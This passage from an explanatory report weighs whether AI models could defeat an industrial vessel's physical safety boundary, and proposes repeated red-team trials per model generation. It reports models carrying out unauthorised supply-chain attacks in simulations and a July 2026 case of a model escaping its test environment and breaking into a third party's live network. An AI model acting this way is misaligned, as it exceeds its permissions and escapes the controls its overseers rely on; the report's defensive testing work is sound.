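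*16 / 60 ≈ 27%*

In nearly three out of four cases, the AI would reach the control network before anyone checked, even if every check would have revealed it. Continuous monitoring could improve those odds, but a boundary that is closed when the attack begins does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts.

The tests also told the models to attack, which a plant owner would not do. Some evidence suggests that models may attack without being told to. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target depends on, such as the update server that both sides of the vessel's safety boundary came to share.

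According to Booz Allen's August report, in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment, found previously unknown software flaws and broke into a third party's live network. This is closer than a simulation to the failure that separation is meant to prevent, since the AI began inside a boundary built to contain it. But the boundary was around a computer test, so the incident is not evidence that an AI could get past a relay and a spring-closed valve.

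The vessel's owner could test that directly. A technician would fill the vessel with a harmless liquid that boils well above 110 °C, put a capable model on the AI's server and instruct it to overheat the vessel using only the connections the real AI would have. A conventional controller with its own thermometer and steam valve would end each trial if the cut-off failed. If the cut-off held in all 30 trials, the owner could be 95% confident that this model would defeat it in no more than about one attempt in ten.

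That result would apply only to the model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors solved it when AISI first tested them. An owner who had tested a similar network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and wrongly believed the network was secure. The owner therefore needs to repeat the trials with each new generation of models or remove the connections they are meant to test.
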